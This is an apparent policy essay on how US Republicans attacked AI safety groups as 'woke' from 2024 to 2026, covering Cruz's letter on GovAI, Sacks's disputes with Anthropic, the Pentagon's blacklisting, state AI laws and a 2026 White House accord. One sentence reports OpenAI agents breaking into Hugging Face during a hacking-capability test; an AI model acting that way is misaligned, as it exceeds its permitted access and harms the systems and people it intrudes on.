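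A Republican president had therefore made bias research relevant to federal contracts, which is further evidence that the subject is not inherently left-wing. A foundation could have paid for methods that detect unfair treatment of both Black job applicants and conservative users. Trump's officials would probably still have been hostile to a project that explained its findings by "unconscious bias" or "systemic racism", concepts the order rejects as ideological. The order also provided no research money, and it does little for people rejected by a private employer's software.

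### The consortium returns

NIST revived its research consortium on 29 May 2026 under a new name without the words "Safety Institute". It invited new members and described six task groups. Four would develop ways to test, measure and document AI systems, and one would deal with chemical and biological security. The remaining group has "Bias Effects" in its name and works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts by reducing misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST did not list discrimination among the problems it would study.

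Some catastrophic-risk work had evidently lapsed as well. NIST described the group on chemical and biological security as a restart, and in July it still expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* told members that much of the earlier work would continue, but members had to sign an amended agreement that limited their public comments about the consortium to an approved statement. The statement mentions "innovative and secure" AI, whereas the original consortium's declared purpose was safe and trustworthy AI. FedScoop saw this as part of a continuing move away from safety.

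### Party politics or defence value

Tests for weapons and cyber-attacks survived these changes better than research on discrimination did. The British government left bias to other teams with less money, and US officials tried to remove fairness and diversity from the language of federal AI research. Both actions fit the fear that work on bias is a political liability. However, tests for weapons and cyber-attacks are useful to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which would have wanted to keep them even if nobody had called bias research left-wing.

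Misinformation helps separate these explanations. Foreign governments use it against the United States, so research on it has defence value, but many American conservatives associate such research with censorship. The Trump administration wanted references to misinformation removed from a guide for ordinary companies, yet NIST included the subject in its work for intelligence analysts. So defence value can't be the only explanation, but political suspicion did not stop officials from studying misinformation where intelligence agencies needed the results.

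Research on losing control of AI has no obvious link to a political party and less direct military use. Lutnick left it out of CAISI's tasks, and the Action Plan justified control research by its value to defence. Only the British government openly treated the risk from AI models themselves as a reason for its institute's work. This suggests that catastrophic-risk research in the United States needed a military purpose as well as distance from bias work.

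Serving national security did not always save a policy either. Trump's officials dropped the reporting duties in Biden's order, even though they were meant to protect national security. In the United States, the work that fared best, such as CAISI's voluntary tests, served national security and placed no new duties on companies. Refusing to support bias research would not have given a funder's project either of these advantages.

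## Whether distance kept the "woke" label off AI safety

From 2024 to 2026, senior Republicans attacked as woke a research centre, a set of donors and an AI company, all known for their concern with catastrophic risk. They should have had little reason to do so if keeping away from bias research protected AI safety groups. Avoiding bias research can keep the label off a group only if that research is what attracts it, so the evidence Republicans cited is more informative than the label itself.

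### Ted Cruz's letter about GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit that Open Philanthropy has funded for years, studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Merrick Garland, President Biden's attorney general, that GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. US law requires people who do political work in the country for a foreign organisation to register with the Justice Department. GovAI's staff had lobbied officials in Washington, commented on federal AI policy and spoken at a Senate forum.

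Cruz published the letter in early December. In a press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), his staff presented it as a request for a Justice Department investigation. In the letter itself (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz made a more limited request, for documents by 12 December to assist "my investigation", and FedScoop reported it as a request for information. GovAI said it was aware of the request. There is no public sign that the department took the matter further before Garland left office in January 2025.

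Most of the letter is about foreign influence, but Cruz also wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". He cited its website, which listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Work on those risks is different from research on biased systems. The federal guidance that Cruz thought GovAI had helped shape dealt with the misuse of powerful models, and the San Francisco conference he objected to was about severe risks from the most advanced ones.

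Still, other people's work on bias affected how Cruz described the whole field. He put "risks" and "safety" in quotation marks and claimed that technocrats and academics defined them as disinformation, "bias and underrepresentation" and risks to the environment. He cited, among other sources, the interim version of an international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned that AI could cause human extinction. That report covered loss of control as well as bias, but Cruz picked out the topics that conservatives like least.

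This is some of the best evidence that the fear of association had a basis, because Cruz did use bias to discredit an organisation that worked on something else. But GovAI could not have prevented this by choosing its projects carefully, since it had no control over what others published under the name of safety. Cruz also had objections unrelated to bias. His warning about falling behind China, which he had also given in committee that July, would apply equally to a law that dealt only with biological weapons.

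### The House report on censorship

In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which treated the Biden administration's AI policy as an attempt to control speech. They objected to officials influencing how companies deal with misinformation and bias, and to federal money for research that could help suppress speech. They also advised Congress to avoid needless AI regulation, arguing that it would give officials leverage over companies.

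Bias work was much more central to this attack than to Cruz's. A foundation that had never funded bias work would have had less to fear from it, although the advice against regulation also applied to rules on catastrophic risk.

The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, followed the report with letters to 16 companies in March 2025. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The recipients included Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the chip designer Nvidia and the defence contractor Palantir. A list this broad is unlikely to reflect each company's record on fairness, so avoiding the subject would not have kept a company off the list.

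In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion or with misinformation, and it ended more than 1,000 in about a month. Many of these grants were for education and few concerned AI. Even so, the cancellations suggest that researchers who studied subjects such as discrimination could lose their income, whereas Cruz's letter seems to have done GovAI little harm. This is partly because catastrophic-risk groups relied mainly on private donors, whose money a president cannot cancel.

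### David Sacks and Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built its reputation on concern about advanced AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. On 14 October 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

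Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature" and argued that companies should be open about what they are building. His essay was a warning about powerful AI, the kind of message that people in AI safety hoped to keep free of party politics.

Within a week Sacks had added the label, writing that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connects this remark with Anthropic's opposition to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, and with its support for SB 53. That California law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and does not regulate bias. Sacks may also have had other state laws in mind,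 but Anthropic's support for a law on catastrophic risk was apparently part of what he meant by "woke".

Sacks also complained about party loyalty. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had chosen to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". He had some grounds for this. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei had publicly likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Anthropic had also recruited several of Biden's officials. The Daily Beast names Tarun Chhabra, the adviser Ben Buchanan, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. It also mentions that Moskovitz, a Democratic donor, was an early investor.

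Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that these appointments had already aggravated people in the Trump administration who worked on AI. In June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican to run its government relations.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, came closer to linking the whole field to the left. According to Nolan, Krishnan argued that effective altruism and the "AI safety lobby" had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry about losing influence. He also accused safety groups of using California to make law for the entire country. Nolan does not report any mention of bias research. Krishnan's complaint fits the view of the forum members who thought Republicans turned against AI safety because Biden's officials had adopted it.

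### A defence based on bias tests

Amodei answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and to staff hired from both parties. He also noted that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which weakens the charge that Anthropic supported it to hurt start-ups.

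Amodei cited outside research on political bias to show that Claude was not unusually left-wing. A January 2025 study by the conservative Manhattan Institute had found Anthropic's main model less biased than most other large developers' models. In a Stanford study of perceived bias, users had rated many rival models as more biased. He conceded that no model is balanced in every reply, and that anyone can pick out answers that make a model look slanted.

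In November Anthropic published more about how it trains and tests Claude to treat political views even-handedly. By then Trump had told federal agencies to buy only models free of ideological bias, so the company had a commercial reason to publicise this work. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as having to prove its political neutrality, but noted that the company had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024.

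Anthropic used bias research to defend itself against the charge of being woke. A developer with no such research to cite could only have asked people to trust it. This applies less to foundations, which have no chatbot for critics to test.

Anthropic is an imperfect test of whether distance from AI ethics kept the "woke" label off, because it had never entirely avoided work on bias. In February 2024 it described testing its model for "misinformation and bias" before elections. But Sacks did not mention that work in his accusations. On a podcast in March 2026, he said his past issues with Anthropic were about its support for a "permissioning regime", under which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quotes him calling that regime "excessively heavy-handed".

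Sacks had reason to present a partly political and personal quarrel as a policy disagreement. But his explanation matches his first post, and he repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, after leaving his job as White House AI adviser (Fortune, 2026).

### The attack on the donors

In November 2025 Sacks also attacked AI safety's funders, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She estimated that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into the subject, and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor.

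Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. That gap cannot show what the donors achieved, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology the government promotes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. If so, warnings about extinction are a poor explanation for their distrust.

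Open Philanthropy replied that leaders "across the political spectrum" saw risks in AI, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. It did not mention bias and did not need to, because Sacks was accusing it of spending money on AI safety itself. This attack is the most direct test of the strategy for the largest catastrophic-risk funder. Sacks's case would have been just as strong if Good Ventures had refused every fairness project it saw.

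Roytburg reports no use of Moskovitz's donations to Democrats in this attack, though they would have been an easy target. The donations came up instead in discussions of Anthropic, where journalists and officials were already listing the company's links to Biden.

### The Pentagon calls a halt

The most serious attack came from the president. By early 2026 the armed forces were using Claude, and the Pentagon wanted access without any limits set by Anthropic. Amodei refused, fearing that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or to control autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon said it did not want to use Claude in these ways and would act within the law, but it kept demanding unrestricted access.

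On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. In a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said the country would never let "a radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth said soldiers would not be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

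Neither of Amodei's limits concerned race, sex or the fairness of automated decisions. Republican voters also don't seem to regard limits on autonomous weapons as a left-wing idea, since most of them supported a treaty against such weapons in the Maryland survey. By this point a company could be called "woke" simply for defying the administration.

Two days later Sacks brought up Anthropic's staff again, in response to an old video in which the investor Marc Andreessen accused the Biden administration of trying to centralise control of AI. Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

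Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that officials had acted unlawfully. She found that they wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its own model, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

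The other case concerned a separate rule the Pentagon had used to exclude Anthropic. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump. The majority thought officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The two judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, also nominated by a Republican president, did not think the law treated a contractor's openly declared restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

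The Pentagon therefore won without having to prove anything about Anthropic's politics. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work, including work by contractors, but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

### Three state laws

Attacks on organisations are hard to compare because Anthropic, GovAI and Good Ventures differ in many ways. State laws allow a more direct comparison. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, while California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk in 2025.

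Colorado's act applied to AI systems that play a large part in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using such systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and most of those businesses had to assess their systems' effects regularly. SB 53, by contrast, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

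On 11 December 2025 Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. The only law he named was Colorado's. He argued that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups, the same complaint he had made about "woke AI" in July.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Discrimination | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
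| Who has duties | Developers, and businesses using AI for important decisions | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Trump's December 2025 order | Criticised by name | Not named | Not named; the governor had yet to sign it |
| Federal lawsuit | Yes | None known | None known |
| Later changes | Delayed in 2025 and replaced in May 2026 | None of substance known | Amended in 2026 |
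| Position in December 2026 | A weaker law, based mainly on notice | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The law about bias clearly fared worst, which supports the claim that a link with discrimination makes AI regulation more vulnerable, at least under Trump. But SB 53 came closer to being criticised in the order than the table suggests. A draft that leaked in November 2025 criticised the California law too, for resting on speculation about catastrophe. The White House removed that passage without explaining why.

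The final order could still be used against state laws on catastrophic risk. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to propose a federal law overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for rules on child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI, but not for rules on catastrophic risk.

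### Why Colorado's law might have failed anyway

Cost is the most obvious alternative explanation. Colorado's act affected banks, landlords, insurers and employers, whereas SB 53 puts its main duties on perhaps a dozen companies. As an invented example, suppose that 5,000 businesses in Colorado each had to spend $20,000 a year, and that ten developers each had to spend $1 million under SB 53. Colorado's act would cost less per business but far more in total ($100 million compared with $10 million). It would also give 5,000 businesses, instead of ten, a reason to complain to their representatives.

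Colorado's act was also in trouble well before Trump's order. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed reservations when he signed it in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They failed to agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. Fear of the "woke" label is unlikely to explain a Democratic governor's doubts, and businesses were lobbying for changes throughout.

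The order in which the states acted may have mattered too. Colorado was the first state to pass a law of this kind, so its legislators had no earlier version to learn from. California's legislators wrote SB 53 to be easier for companies to accept after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and had proposed an early version of its exemption for smaller companies. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. So the two laws on catastrophic risk had already lost some of the provisions that companies disliked most.

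In 2024 Illinois banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and job applicants, and required them to give notice when they use it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump's order. It covers many businesses but doesn't require the regular assessments that made Colorado's act expensive. Trump didn't name Illinois, which would have been an obvious second example if he had simply been looking for laws about bias. He may have thought one example was enough, so this is only weak evidence that the burden on business mattered more to him than the subject.

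Congress has since considered the opposite approach. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced two state AI safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with federal rules on the same risks, but left state laws against discrimination in place.

### Republicans who wanted tougher rules

Some Republicans supported rules on catastrophic risk that went well beyond SB 53. On 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed that law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them before release to an Energy Department testing programme, which would check for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon. Anyone who released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

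Hawley is a conservative Republican and Blumenthal a liberal Democrat, so the bill shows that catastrophic risk could still win support from both parties after three years of complaints about "woke AI". That support did not depend on keeping catastrophic risk strictly separate from other causes, since the senators also listed damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market among the harms the programme should consider.

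In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a framework for AI law that combined licences for developers of powerful models with consumer protections. People would be told when AI made a decision against them and could ask a human to review it. AI ethics researchers have long asked for similar protections, and Hawley accepted them when they were presented as rights for consumers in general. This suggests that how legislators describe a protection, and whom they say it protects, may matter more to Republicans like him than which research field it comes from.

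Hawley did not win his party's support, and the bill has not become law. Republicans were divided mainly over whether to regulate the industry at all. Hawley wanted to require companies to get permission before releasing a model, and Sacks objected to that requirement.

### The accord of September 2026

Events in summer 2026 put more pressure on the White House to act. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. But Trump was not persuaded that the government needed new rules. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios.

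On 29 September, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies. Its main commitments are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

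Anthropic, one of the six companies, signed seven months after Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and four days after it lost in the appeals court. Google signed too, despite the Gemini episode that had made it a symbol of "woke AI". Being called woke evidently did not stop a company from reaching a safety agreement with Trump, provided the agreement imposed no legal duties.

The Democrats' midterm victory changes who can make such charges with official power. From January 2027, Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and Jordan will no longer chair the House Judiciary Committee or be able to issue its subpoenas. Trump will still control the Justice Department, which sued over Colorado's law, and the Pentagon, which blacklisted Anthropic.
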